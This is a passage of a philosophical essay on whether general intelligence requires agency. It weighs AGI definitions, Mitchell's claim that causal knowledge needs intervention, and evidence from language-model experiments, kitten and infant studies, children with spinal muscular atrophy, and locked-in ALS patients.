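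Another problem is that Legg and Hutter's formula requires very little agency. An agent needn't want anything, because its rewards come from outside, and it needn't act on purpose. Legg and Hutter say that the agent, π, could be an algorithm that outputs the digits of the square root of *e*. A text predictor qualifies, with prompts as its observations and words as its actions. But the commenter who made agency part of the definition of intelligence also said that GPT on its own isn't an agent. That is false in Legg and Hutter's sense of "agent". If the commenter meant something more demanding, Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't show that intelligence requires it.

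### Autonomy as a separate ingredient

Some writers explicitly add a richer kind of agency to the definition of AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building AGI, reads the letters as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". He means a system that combines high autonomy (independence of action, with relatively little outside input or oversight), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wrote that so far only humans had all three. Hawking was highly autonomous in this sense, although he depended on other people for almost everything physical.

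Aguirre's definition depends on intelligence and agency being separable, though it is sometimes useful to people who think they aren't. If general intelligence automatically brought autonomy, he would not need to list autonomy as well. He also hopes that people will build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable but does not have all three properties at high levels. His definition therefore makes AGI an agent, but it does not make agency part of general competence at cognitive tasks. His definition of AGI isn't entirely settled, either. One passage of the essay defines "full" AGI as a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without mentioning autonomy, although Aguirre soon adds that it would work autonomously and need no help or oversight.

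Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind left autonomy out of their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grades systems by performance and generality. Its six principles, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, include "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes" and "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". A system that can do a task at a given level has reached that level even if nobody uses it, since laws or public opinion might keep it out of use for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Morris and colleagues then consider autonomy, together with risk, as a question about how people use the system. By the same distinction between capability and deployment, a physicist keeps his level while his speaking device is being repaired.

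*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google researchers, builds on these levels by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already drawn up a similar list, based on the tests that psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this on ten abilities worth 10 per cent each, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, several kinds of memory, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

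Agency isn't one of the ten abilities. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from that tradition, including kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out bodily skills because they wanted to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". They test planning, but only as *devising* a sequence of actions. They also define a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say such types of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

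So this definition should treat Hawking well, but the detailed tests don't entirely follow the stated aim. Under speed, Hendrycks and colleagues score how fast a system can write, how fast it reacts to one signal or to a choice of several, and how many circles it can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds. Each of these is worth one point in a hundred. Another three points are for a voice that responds promptly and doesn't sound robotic. Hawking wrote very slowly in his last years, and his synthesiser was famous for sounding like a robot. He could have lost all seven points, and since only 100 per cent signifies AGI, a machine that matched his mind and his output exactly would have failed. (Reaction times do partly reflect the speed of thought, so perhaps not every one of those points is about actuators.)

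The definition is also unclear about initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the structure of the tests suggests autonomous agency is not part of the concept, but that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system that solved every problem it was given but never initiated anything would apparently get full marks.

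### An argument from disorders

Definitions like these mostly state where agency belongs and don't argue that intelligence would be impossible without it. Kugele and Franklin (2020) do argue for this in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, where they say a generally intelligent system is likely to need all three properties in the title.

Kugele and Franklin define an autonomous agent as one that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. To have an agenda, the agent must prefer some states of the environment to others and select its actions accordingly. Their standard for "own" is lower than the word suggests, because they count ordinary reinforcement-learning programs as autonomous even though the preferences of those programs come from a reward function that a programmer usually writes. An agent isn't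 autonomous if it acts at random, or if a parasite or a disease has subverted its agenda or its way of selecting actions.

A cognitive agent can think about things that are not in front of it, as people do when they plan, remember or daydream. A thermostat can't do this, but Kugele and Franklin say it was possible for Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011.

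"Intentional" in the paper's title refers to aboutness, as a footnote explains, and not to doing things on purpose. So the paper doesn't argue that intelligence requires intentions, although its title might give that impression. Its example of a system without aboutness is BERT, a 2018 language model that outperformed human experts on some language tasks. The paper compares the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every word leads to other words the learner can't understand. To connect its words to the world, according to the paper, BERT would need images, sounds and other experiences. This means it would have to perceive, but not obviously that it would have to act (whether learning depends on acting is a separate question).

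For each property, Kugele and Franklin argue that people and animals with less of it suffer from certain disorders, so a system with none of it couldn't be generally intelligent. For autonomy, the disorders are anhedonia (an inability to feel pleasure, or a loss of interest in activities), attention disorders, and motor disorders such as Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds. They conclude from these that a complete absence of autonomy is "surely inconsistent with general intelligence". They present the link between the disorders and reduced autonomy as their belief, and cite no clinical research for it.

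The inference holds only if general intelligence falls as autonomy falls, and these disorders are poor evidence that it does. Most people with Tourette's syndrome have ordinary intelligence. A man whose arm jerks while he is doing a crossword has less control over his arm, but he is worse at crosswords only in so far as the jerk distracts him. People with attention disorders score somewhat lower on intelligence tests on average, but their scores overlap heavily with everyone else's, and a test that takes an hour of concentration is partly a test of attention. Someone with anhedonia may stop solving problems because she no longer cares about the answers, but her ability to solve them may be much the same.

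Other patients fit the argument's description of reduced autonomy far better. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described people with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, who would sit for hours without starting to do anything. When someone prompted them, they could answer questions and perform well on tests of intellect. Their autonomy had fallen a long way, but their measured intelligence had not. Kugele and Franklin could reply that a patient who answers an examiner still has an agenda for as long as the examination lasts, which seems fair. A small amount of autonomy might be necessary for intelligence even if people can lose most of it and still think clearly, but the disorders don't show that it is.

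Their case for the cognitive property is more convincing. A system that could respond only to its immediate input would do badly at problems that take several steps, which is a failure of intelligence. The case for aboutness has the same weakness as the case for autonomy. Kugele and Franklin cite delusions as a sign of reduced aboutness, but a man who believes that his neighbour is poisoning him has a belief about his neighbour, and that belief couldn't be false if it weren't about anything.

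Hawking would probably have counted as autonomous under their definition even without his equipment, because motor neurone disease subverted neither his preferences nor his way of choosing between actions. It stopped him from carrying out the actions he chose. Kugele and Franklin describe autonomy as being *capable* of acting on an agenda, so they too need to say whether this requires working muscles.

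### What people want from a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that disagreements of this kind are partly about values. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that people use it to describe and evaluate at the same time, as they do with health. Anyone who defines AGI is therefore also deciding which abilities are worth having and which machines are worth building. Aguirre has a good reason to include autonomy, because he wants to regulate dangerous systems and a system that acts by itself is more dangerous than one that waits for a question. A psychologist who wants to know whether a silent patient can still reason has an equally good reason to leave it out.

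Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give physical action as one example. They complain that Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks without explaining why, although such tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones. By contrast, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should have to enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee. Several writers have since included his test in definitions of AGI, although Hawking would have failed it for most of his career.

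They also question the assumption, which they attribute to Legg and Hutter, that intelligence is only a means to whatever goals an agent has. One could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. That would require more agency than Legg and Hutter's formula does, since an agent would need its own view of the goals that other people set for it. But a paralysed woman could exercise this kind of agency without moving, for example by deciding that a theorem isn't worth proving.

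In criticising standard tests, they report disability advocates' complaint that the tests are ableist because they ignore how disabled people perform in a wider social context. This complicates the Hawking case. Someone who takes the complaint seriously may want to rate Hawking together with his device and his assistants, as he actually worked, rather than his brain in isolation. This gives him full credit for what he did with their help, but it also makes the equipment part of what is being rated, so his score drops from 0.65 to 0.075 when the device is switched off. Rating the brain alone avoids that drop but treats his usual way of working as irrelevant.

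Part of this dispute is about facts, so values can't settle all of it. Discussing whether AGI must work the way human minds do, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues remark that "Settling open-ended empirical questions through definitions is bad epistemic practice." The same applies to agency. If only agents can have general intelligence by definition, then a system that reasoned as well as any human but never acted would not count as generally intelligent, and researchers would need another term to ask whether anyone could build one.

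## Does intelligence have to be learned by acting?

Even if the definition of general intelligence leaves agency out, acting could still be necessary for becoming generally intelligent. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) argues that it is in *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence*, an extract from his book *Free Agents*. A generally intelligent system, he says, has to cope with situations it has never met. It must therefore know what causes what, because a regularity may fail when circumstances change. Night always follows day, for example, but day doesn't cause night. Mitchell thinks the only way to really know that X causes Y is to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. A system that only receives data can't do this, so he concludes that it won't become generally intelligent. The system doesn't need a physical body, since a program acting in a simulated environment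 might be enough.

A mathematical result gives some support to the idea that generality requires causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes Richens and Everitt's finding from the year before that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The 2025 paper itself is about agents that pursue new goals in the *same* environment, and finds that they don't need to know how variables at a given moment affect one another. General intelligence presumably includes coping with new environments, so it is reasonable to accept Mitchell's premise.

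The claim that causal knowledge comes only from intervention is harder to defend, and his own example counts against it. Astronomers know why night comes, although nobody has stopped the Earth turning to test the explanation. They combined observations of the sky with mechanics, which people had learned partly by pushing and dropping things. The explanation may therefore have required intervening on something, but not on the Earth itself.

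Chai and Railton (2025) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, that every action tests the agent's picture of the world, because the agent expects a certain result and that result may not come. They mention AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, whose developers argued that it got better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton also think that intelligence could only have evolved together with the agency that sustains it. That may well be right about animals, but it is a claim about how intelligence arose on Earth, and a machine can inherit the results of that history without going through it.

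### Two explanations for one diary

An example illustrates Mitchell's worry. For 100 nights, a woman records in a diary whether she drank coffee that evening and how she slept.

| | Slept badly | Slept well |
|---|---|---|
| Drank coffee | 41 | 9 |
| No coffee | 9 | 41 |

One explanation is that coffee keeps her awake. If so, she sleeps badly after 82 per cent of the evenings when she drinks it and 18 per cent of the evenings when she doesn't.

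The other is that coffee does nothing to her. Half of her evenings come before a deadline at work, which the diary doesn't mention. Before a deadline she drinks coffee nine times in ten and, quite separately, sleeps badly nine times in ten. On other evenings each of these happens one time in ten. The share of nights with both coffee and bad sleep should then be

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.41$$

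which is again 41 nights in 100. The other three numbers match too. Statisticians call the deadline a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together although neither affects the other. Another thousand nights of the same diary wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same proportions.

Now suppose she tosses a coin every evening and drinks coffee only if it lands heads. A deadline can't affect the coin. If coffee keeps her awake, she will sleep badly on 82 per cent of the nights when the coin lands heads, compared with 50 per cent if it doesn't keep her awake. A few dozen nights would probably be enough to tell whether it does.

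Observation can fail even without a hidden cause. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, compare a chain, in which one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, with a fork, in which the second causes both of the others. Coffee might cause bad sleep, which causes headaches. Or bad sleep might cause the headaches and also make her drink more coffee. If the diary doesn't record what came first, both stories predict that coffee and headaches go together, and that the connection disappears once you compare only nights of equally bad sleep. But making her drink coffee would bring on headaches only if the chain is right. (Roy and Parbhoo say that observations can in principle separate these two graphs. They can't; this is a textbook case of two that observations leave tied.)

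The diary also shows a limit to Chai and Railton's point. The woman acted every evening for 100 nights, no doubt with expectations about how she would sleep, but learned nothing about coffee's effect because deadlines led her to drink it and could also have caused her bad nights. Acting separates the two explanations only if she chooses when to drink coffee independently of her deadlines. A person can also test an expectation without acting, as a forecaster does by looking out of the window.

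The same distinction applies to a suggestion in New Savanna's *Intelligence requires agency* (2023), a blog post about Mitchell's argument. A language model in training repeatedly guesses the next word, and the training process corrects it when it is wrong. The post calls this "a kind of micro-level agency", though it places the agency in the training process rather than in the model. Each guess tests an expectation but has no effect on what the next word is, so guessing is closer to forecasting than to tossing the coin.

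### Reading about other people's experiments

If the woman writes down the results of her coin-toss experiment, a friend who reads them learns as much about how coffee affects her as she does. The friend needs to know that coin tosses determined when she drank it, but doesn't need to have tossed the coin or made the coffee. Most people's causal knowledge is secondhand in this way, including their knowledge that arsenic is poisonous, which hardly anyone has tested.

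I think the best reply to Mitchell is that the coffee example shows that somebody has to intervene, but not that it has to be the learner. Human writing is full of reports of interventions, from clinical trials to accounts of someone fixing a boiler. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes this point about scientific writing, noting that a textbook's explanation of what happens to a system when you clamp one part of it is a report of an intervention, and that a language model learns from many such sentences.

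In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested how well a system can learn causal strategies without acting. They built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner never acted during training and only learned to predict what the expert would do.

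In all the training systems, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act for itself in systems where D was the main influence on E. The learner experimented, discovered the connection, and earned close to the best possible reward when asked to raise E. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations. A second version had ten variables, and a cue marked five of them as relevant. There, the learner correctly experimented on combinations of variables it had never seen anyone test.

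Researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. It had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In the four worked examples it was given, the answer was always one of two of these features. Chinchilla could still identify the third feature when that was the answer to a new problem, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

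So a system can learn *how* to experiment by watching, but it still has to experiment to find out about a new system. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed in a follow-up test that observing wasn't enough at that stage. Their systems were small, and they expected active learning to be more effective in general. The learner already had the ability to experiment when training ended, and afterwards it gained a means of using that ability. A defender of Mitchell could say that it became competent only once it could act, but the same distinction between capacity and means applies to a paralysed person.

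### What later experiments added

A learner that has records of interventions may not use them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built 50 artificial worlds in which raising X raised Y, but a hidden cause made X and Y tend to move in opposite directions. Small language models, trained from scratch, saw four records from a world and had to predict how Y would change if someone set X. With four observations, the model got the direction right in 7 worlds and backwards in 29. With four interventions, it was right in 41 and backwards in 4, which is about what chance variation in the records would produce. With two observations and two interventions, it was right in only 18.

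The third result is interesting because the model did badly even though half its evidence was good. It got the direction backwards in 19 worlds, slightly more often than it got it right, and predicted almost no effect in the other 13. When Xun deleted the observations from that model's input, without retraining it, most of its answers had the direction right. This is one author's preprint about toy worlds, and a larger model did worse even with interventions alone, mostly by predicting almost no effect. Still, the result suggests that passive learners can learn to use other people's experiments and then fail to apply that ability.

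Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, finds a related fault in ordinary next-word training, which doesn't teach a model to rely only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text. More data or a larger model doesn't fix this. Arpit's remedy is a different way of training on text. If it works as reported, the fault came from the training method and not from the model's lack of experience in acting.

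Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, come closer to Mitchell's idea. They ran a simulator twice from the same saved moment, once with an action and once with a reference action, and trained a model to predict the difference between the outcomes. On one measure, the model's errors about the effects of actions were 28.4 per cent lower than those of a model trained on the same data in the usual way. Interventions clearly mattered, but the researchers arranged them, so the improvement did not require the model to choose its own actions.

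Choosing their own tests seems to help people learn. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults an on-screen machine and four objects, some of which could turn it on. In the harder version, two particular objects had to be on the machine together. One group of 51 tested whatever combinations they liked, and 69 per cent identified exactly the right objects. Another 51 watched the first group's tests, with the same results, and only 45 per cent succeeded. Both groups had the same information, so something else must explain the difference. Presumably people pay more attention to tests they have thought of, or choose tests that settle what they are unsure about.

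A third group proposed their own tests but received the results of somebody else's, and 12 per cent of them succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that learners need to see the outcomes of the interventions they choose. I wouldn't put much weight on the 12 per cent, because someone who asks about objects 1 and 2 and gets the answer for objects 3 and 4 is worse off than someone who simply watches. It matters more for Mitchell's claim that 45 per cent of the people who only watched got the answer.

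Six language models also did the task, running their own tests. On the harder version, OpenAI's GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts and the weakest model did so in 1 of 24, compared with 34 of 51 for the people who could run their own tests. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remained below the top humans, but they chose the "top humans" for having perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

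Models do worse as the systems get more complicated. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), 13 models used limited resources to run experiments on artificial systems, and 94.5 per cent of their mistakes came from badly designed experiments and the rest from wrong conclusions. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), Deb, Shah and Krishnan scored methods on how well they recovered the direction of causal connections. A classical statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions got 42.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 31.7 and GPT-5.4 got 22.9, slightly less than random guessing at 23.6. Deb and colleagues present the results as a check on the benchmark, and random guessing evidently does too well on it.

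You'd expect roughly this pattern if reading teaches a system to interpret experiments better than it teaches it to plan them. The pattern also fits a weaker form of Mitchell's view, in which practice is useful. But these benchmarks can't show what caused the weakness, because present models differ in many ways besides how much they learned by acting, and developers train most of them partly by trial and reward.

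### Kittens, babies and wheelchairs

Developmental psychologists have asked a similar question about living creatures for much longer. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and bars and chains transmitted its movements to a small gondola carrying the other, so both saw much the same thing. Within weeks, the kittens that had walked would reach out a paw when lowered towards a table, and they avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The kittens from the gondola mostly did neither.

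The kitten carousel experiment doesn't prove that perception has to be learned by acting, though people often cite it as proof. The kittens carried in the gondola could move their heads and shuffle their paws, so they weren't entirely passive, and they behaved normally after two days of running about in a lit room. In the 1980s Richard Walk and his colleagues reported that kittens could learn to avoid the visual cliff without walking around if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars. The kittens in the gondola may mainly have been bored. The tests also measured how well a kitten could guide its movements by sight, not general intelligence.

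Joseph Campos and his colleagues studied what happens when babies start to move around. In some experiments, they lowered babies over the deep side of a visual cliff. The babies who could crawl had faster heartbeats, a sign of wariness, while babies of the same age who couldn't crawl did not. In 1988 Rosanne Kermoian and Campos found that, among babies of eight and a half months, those who crawled were better at finding hidden objects than those who didn't. Babies who couldn't crawl but had spent time in a wheeled walker also did better.

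Comparing crawlers with non-crawlers can't establish that crawling causes the difference, because a baby whose brain matures early may crawl early and find hidden objects early even if crawling contributes nothing. Evidence from baby walkers helps a little, though the parents who provide them may differ in other ways. In 2013, Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning babies who could not yet crawl to drive a small motorised device. The drivers became warier of heights than the babies in the control group, and more sensitive to visual signs of their own movement. So moving oneself around causes some mental changes, at least in how babies perceive and respond to space.

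In a 2012 study, Maria Jones and colleagues gave powered wheelchairs for a year to half of a group of 28 children, chosen at random. The children were aged 14 to 30 months and had severe motor impairments. Those given wheelchairs improved more than the others in understanding language and in mobility, and their need for help with moving around and caring for themselves fell more. The study found no significant advantage in their cognition scores. With 14 children in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this result is weak evidence in either direction.

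There is little other evidence. *Wheelchair interventions, services and provision for disabled children*, a systematic review, found ten studies of whether wheelchairs and related equipment benefit children. Only one was a randomised trial, with 28 children, and the reviewers rated its quality as moderate. A later randomised trial, *Powered Mobility Device Use and Developmental Change of Young Children* (Logan, Sloane and colleagues, 2023), included 24 children aged one to three who had cerebral palsy or were likely to develop it. But every child used two devices for eight weeks each, and only the order was randomised. That design can compare the devices, but it can't show how the children would have developed without either.

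### Children who can hardly move

If intelligence depended on a lot of physical action, children who have never been able to move much should fall far behind. Spinal muscular atrophy is a useful test because it weakens the muscles, often from the first months of life, but usually spares the parts of the brain that matter most for thought. Many children with type 2, the form of intermediate severity, learn to sit but never walk without support.

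In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested the intelligence of 96 children and adolescents with the disease, 45 of their healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The average scores were about 110, 107 and 104, respectively. Adolescents with the disease did better than healthy ones on verbal tests, perhaps because they had spent more time talking and reading. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer gave toddlers with the disease a search task in which an experimenter carried a toy under several cloths and left it under one of them. Healthy toddlers tend to reach for the last cloth the hand visited. The toddlers with the disease, who had weak arms, made this mistake less often, and in a later experiment healthy toddlers also improved when they wore weights on their arms. Both groups apparently had more time to think because they reached more slowly.

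The evidence is less clear for type 1 spinal muscular atrophy, the most severe form, in which babies never sit unaided and, before recent treatments, usually died young without a ventilator. In a 2017 study, Graziela Polido and colleagues had children with type 1 match pairs of pictures using an eye tracker, and found that they were slower and made more errors than healthy children. Lack of movement might explain this, but so might breathing problems, long hospital stays, missed schooling or direct effects of the disease on the brain.

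Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested a narrower version of the idea in 2016. According to some theories, we understand other people's actions by simulating their movements in our own motor system. If so, people born without arms should find arm movements harder to understand, because they can't simulate movements they have never made. Across eight experiments, five people born with missing or severely shortened arms were about as good as other people at perceiving, predicting and remembering arm movements, though with some variation. Evidently, people don't need to have performed an action themselves to understand it. But these five had done a great deal with their feet and mouths, and had grown up watching people with arms.

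None of these people was completely unable to act. Babies with severe spinal muscular atrophy can usually move their eyes and some of their face. A baby who looks at a light has some control over what she sees next. If she cries and her mother comes, she has made that happen. An older child can experiment by asking someone else to put the red block on top of a tower and seeing whether it falls.

The same is true of children with several severe disabilities. *Enhanced Steering and Drive Adaptations of Modified Ride-On Toy Cars* describes seven children under five with cerebral palsy, none of whom could speak. One three-year-old, whose reaching was very poor, communicated with gestures, followed directions about three-quarters of the time and understood cause and effect. In *The effects of family directed power mobility*, young children with severe multiple impairments all learned to drive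 a ride-on toy. Those who used a joystick began to move themselves after a short period of free exploration, without specific training. Evidently they were able to learn, or already knew, that pushing something makes something happen.

These cases are strong evidence against the claim that a child has to crawl, walk or handle things to become intelligent, but they don't refute the claim that a child has to have some control over something. I don't know of anyone who developed without any means of action, not even gaze or crying, and it is hard to see how anyone would discover that such a person was intelligent. Adults who lose all movement don't test this claim, because they have already learned what they know. This minimal version of the learning argument may be true of humans, but the studies haven't tested it.

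### Grounding without a body

Some researchers think that what a mind needs from action is *grounding*, the connection between its symbols and the things they refer to outside the symbol system. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a mind can be grounded without a body. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience, and argue that a purely digital agent could have all four. Their example is a language model that runs on a server, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and tries to make a set amount of money online by a deadline. If a website blocks it, it can ask a cooperative person for help, but it has to come up with the ideas itself.

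This is a plausible description of an agent that learns from consequences without having a body. If its software doesn't sell, it learns something about its customers. But Ma and Narayanan keep Mitchell's assumption about causality. They say that a program which only manipulates symbols, without interacting, couldn't generalise beyond its training. The learner that Lampinen and colleagues trained is a problem for this claim. It learned without interacting, and what it learned carried over to causal connections absent from its training, although it had to interact to find those connections.

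In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a generally intelligent agent has to be embodied. Much of their apparent disagreement with Ma and Narayanan is about the word "embodied". Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it receives input from an environment and acts on it, while Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for presence in the physical world. A simulated robot in a simulated kitchen is therefore embodied under the first definition but not the second. Some of the disagreement is real, because Fellous and colleagues generally expect a body to have a shape and physical limits, even in simulation, and the agent selling software has neither.

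People who think intelligence has to be learned by acting rely mainly on the fact that every generally intelligent creature we know of has a body. These creatures also all have a metabolism and fish ancestors, which few people think an intelligent machine would need. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists grounding among 23 requirements for general intelligence. Bakshi admits that human intelligence is the only example available, and he tries to separate what any intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have. He includes grounding partly because people build their concepts out of bodily experience. That may be how most people do it, but some people born without arms seem to have acquired a normal understanding of reaching and grasping in some other way.

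Miller's master's thesis in logic, *An Eye for an 'I'* (2025), gives a more specific reason why a body might help. A program that had learned the video game Breakout did badly when someone moved the paddle slightly up the screen, while people adapted almost at once. Miller suggests that people transfer skills easily because they use the same hands and eyes for every task, whereas moving the paddle changed the program's only means of acting. This is speculative and concerns how efficiently a system learns. It also doesn't obviously require a physical body, since a program that always worked through the same keyboard and screen would have constant controls too.

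Chai and Railton describe a case between these positions, in which smart glasses watch someone cook and tell her what to do next. The system has no limbs and affects the kitchen only through her, but it can see whether the sauce thickened after it told her to turn up the heat. Chai and Railton call this "situated" agency and expect embodied agency to bring further gains, because a robot has to model space, motion and its own condition. Situated agency still seems to be enough for grounding, because the system can see the sauce it talks about and learn that it was wrong about it. A child in a wheelchair who directs someone else's hands learns about towers of blocks in much the same way.

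## Does thought survive the loss of every means of action?

Adults who lose all movement can show whether intelligence lasts once action stops, though not whether it needs action to develop. Most locked-in patients don't test this, because they can still move their eyes. *Locked Out* (2017), an article on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces (devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands or text), uses a 1979 classification. A person in the classical locked-in state is mute and almost wholly paralysed but can blink and look up and down. In the completely locked-in state, they can't move their eyes either.

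Losing control of the eyes makes a large practical difference. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking after a stroke. Patients in the completely locked-in state can't blink at a letter board or use an eye tracker. This state occurs mainly in the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, among patients who have chosen to go on living with a ventilator.

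Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) note in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* that doctors have no agreed clinical definition of the completely locked-in state and in practice go by whether the patient has any means of communication. The diagnosis therefore depends partly on what equipment is available and how patiently someone watches the patient's face.

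Total paralysis doesn't stop thought straight away. In 1947 Scott Smith, an anaesthetist in Utah, let colleagues inject him with more than enough of the muscle-paralysing drug curare to stop his breathing, while they kept him ventilated. Afterwards he said his mind had been clear throughout, and he could report what people had said around him. This counted against the claim, made by psychologists such as John B. Watson, that thinking consists largely of tiny movements of the speech muscles. But the experiment doesn't show whether thought survives long-term paralysis, because Smith knew the drug would soon wear off, whereas someone with ALS may lie still for years.

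### The extinction hypothesis

A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will gradually stop pressing it if the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, asked whether the same thing happens to thoughts. A locked-in woman who wants water can ask for it by looking at letters, and somebody brings it. Once she can no longer move her eyes, her attempts to ask have no effect. On this hypothesis, she would eventually stop forming intentions at all, though she might still hear sounds and feel touch. *Locked Out* quotes the predicted result as a "cessation of voluntary cognitive activity, goal directed thinking and imagery."

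If this is right, useful intelligence can't outlast agency for long. Kübler and Birbaumer's evidence came from patients trained to use brain-computer interfaces, 29 with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases, at different stages of paralysis. Most had learned to push slow voltage shifts in their brain waves up or down. The more paralysed patients did worse overall, but the correlation disappears without the seven who were completely locked in, none of whom achieved even a reliable yes or no.

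The hypothesis predicts a sudden drop at the point where intentions stop having effects. But the evidence for this drop comes from seven people, in whom the other effects of late ALS were probably also most advanced. *A Comparison of Two Spelling Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a later study of locked-in patients, also found no correlation between impairment and performance, although the two most impaired people did worst with both systems.

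Even if the comparison with conditioning holds, it doesn't imply that the ability to think is lost. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever because it no longer delivers food will often start again after a rest, and it relearns quickly when the food returns. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (Birbaumer, 2024) describes a similar case from the 1960s. The psychologist Edward Taub cut the sensory nerves from one arm of some monkeys and left the motor nerves intact. The monkeys stopped using the arm, as if it were paralysed. When Taub tied up the good arm for several weeks, they began feeding themselves with the affected arm again, which showed that they had kept the ability to use it.

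Thoughts also have consequences inside the head. A man who decides to remember a song gets to enjoy it. Rewards like this don't depend on muscles, so it isn't clear why all goal-directed thinking should die away along with thinking aimed at outward results. Birbaumer expects it to because he takes seriously the theory that all thought originates in movement, which the psychologist Margaret Washburn defended in 1916. He suggests that someone paralysed from before birth would never form the idea of a house, however often people carried her in and out of one. He grants that evidence from his own patients can't prove this.

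His position has softened at times. *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)* allows that the loss may be only partial. It proposes reaching these patients through Pavlovian conditioning, in which the brain learns to associate one stimulus with another and the patient doesn't have to do anything for a reward.

### Other reasons for silence

When a patient fails to use an interface, the researchers know only that they got no usable signal. The cause may be ALS itself, which often damages the frontal and temporal lobes as well as the motor neurons. In a minority of patients it causes a dementia that takes away initiative and planning, and an observer at the bedside could not distinguish this from extinction.

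In 2024 Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues described a woman with ALS who had used an implanted interface at home for seven years. She used the implant more as she lost control of her eye tracker, but eventually her control of the implant became unreliable too. The researchers found no fault in the device, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain was shrinking. Extinction doesn't explain this well, because her attempts had succeeded for years before they began to fail. The researchers thought the disease was the most likely cause, though they couldn't rule out others.

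Sleep is another problem. *Locked Out* reports that recordings from inside one completely locked-in patient's skull showed fragments of deep sleep scattered through the day, some lasting only tens of seconds. A patient who doesn't move can't show that he has nodded off in the middle of a question. His senses may also be failing. Eyes that never blink dry out, which makes a screen useless. Vibration on the skin no longer produced a brain response in one patient whom researchers followed into complete paralysis.

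The equipment may also explain some of the failures, because scalp electrodes pick up signals only after they have passed through bone and skin, and many patients got only a short trial with them. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes one late-stage patient with a working interface who learned new associations between stimuli and grouped them as healthy people do, although the learning may have been slower. But that patient could still control an interface, so we can't draw conclusions from this result about the seven who couldn't.

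### The near-infrared study

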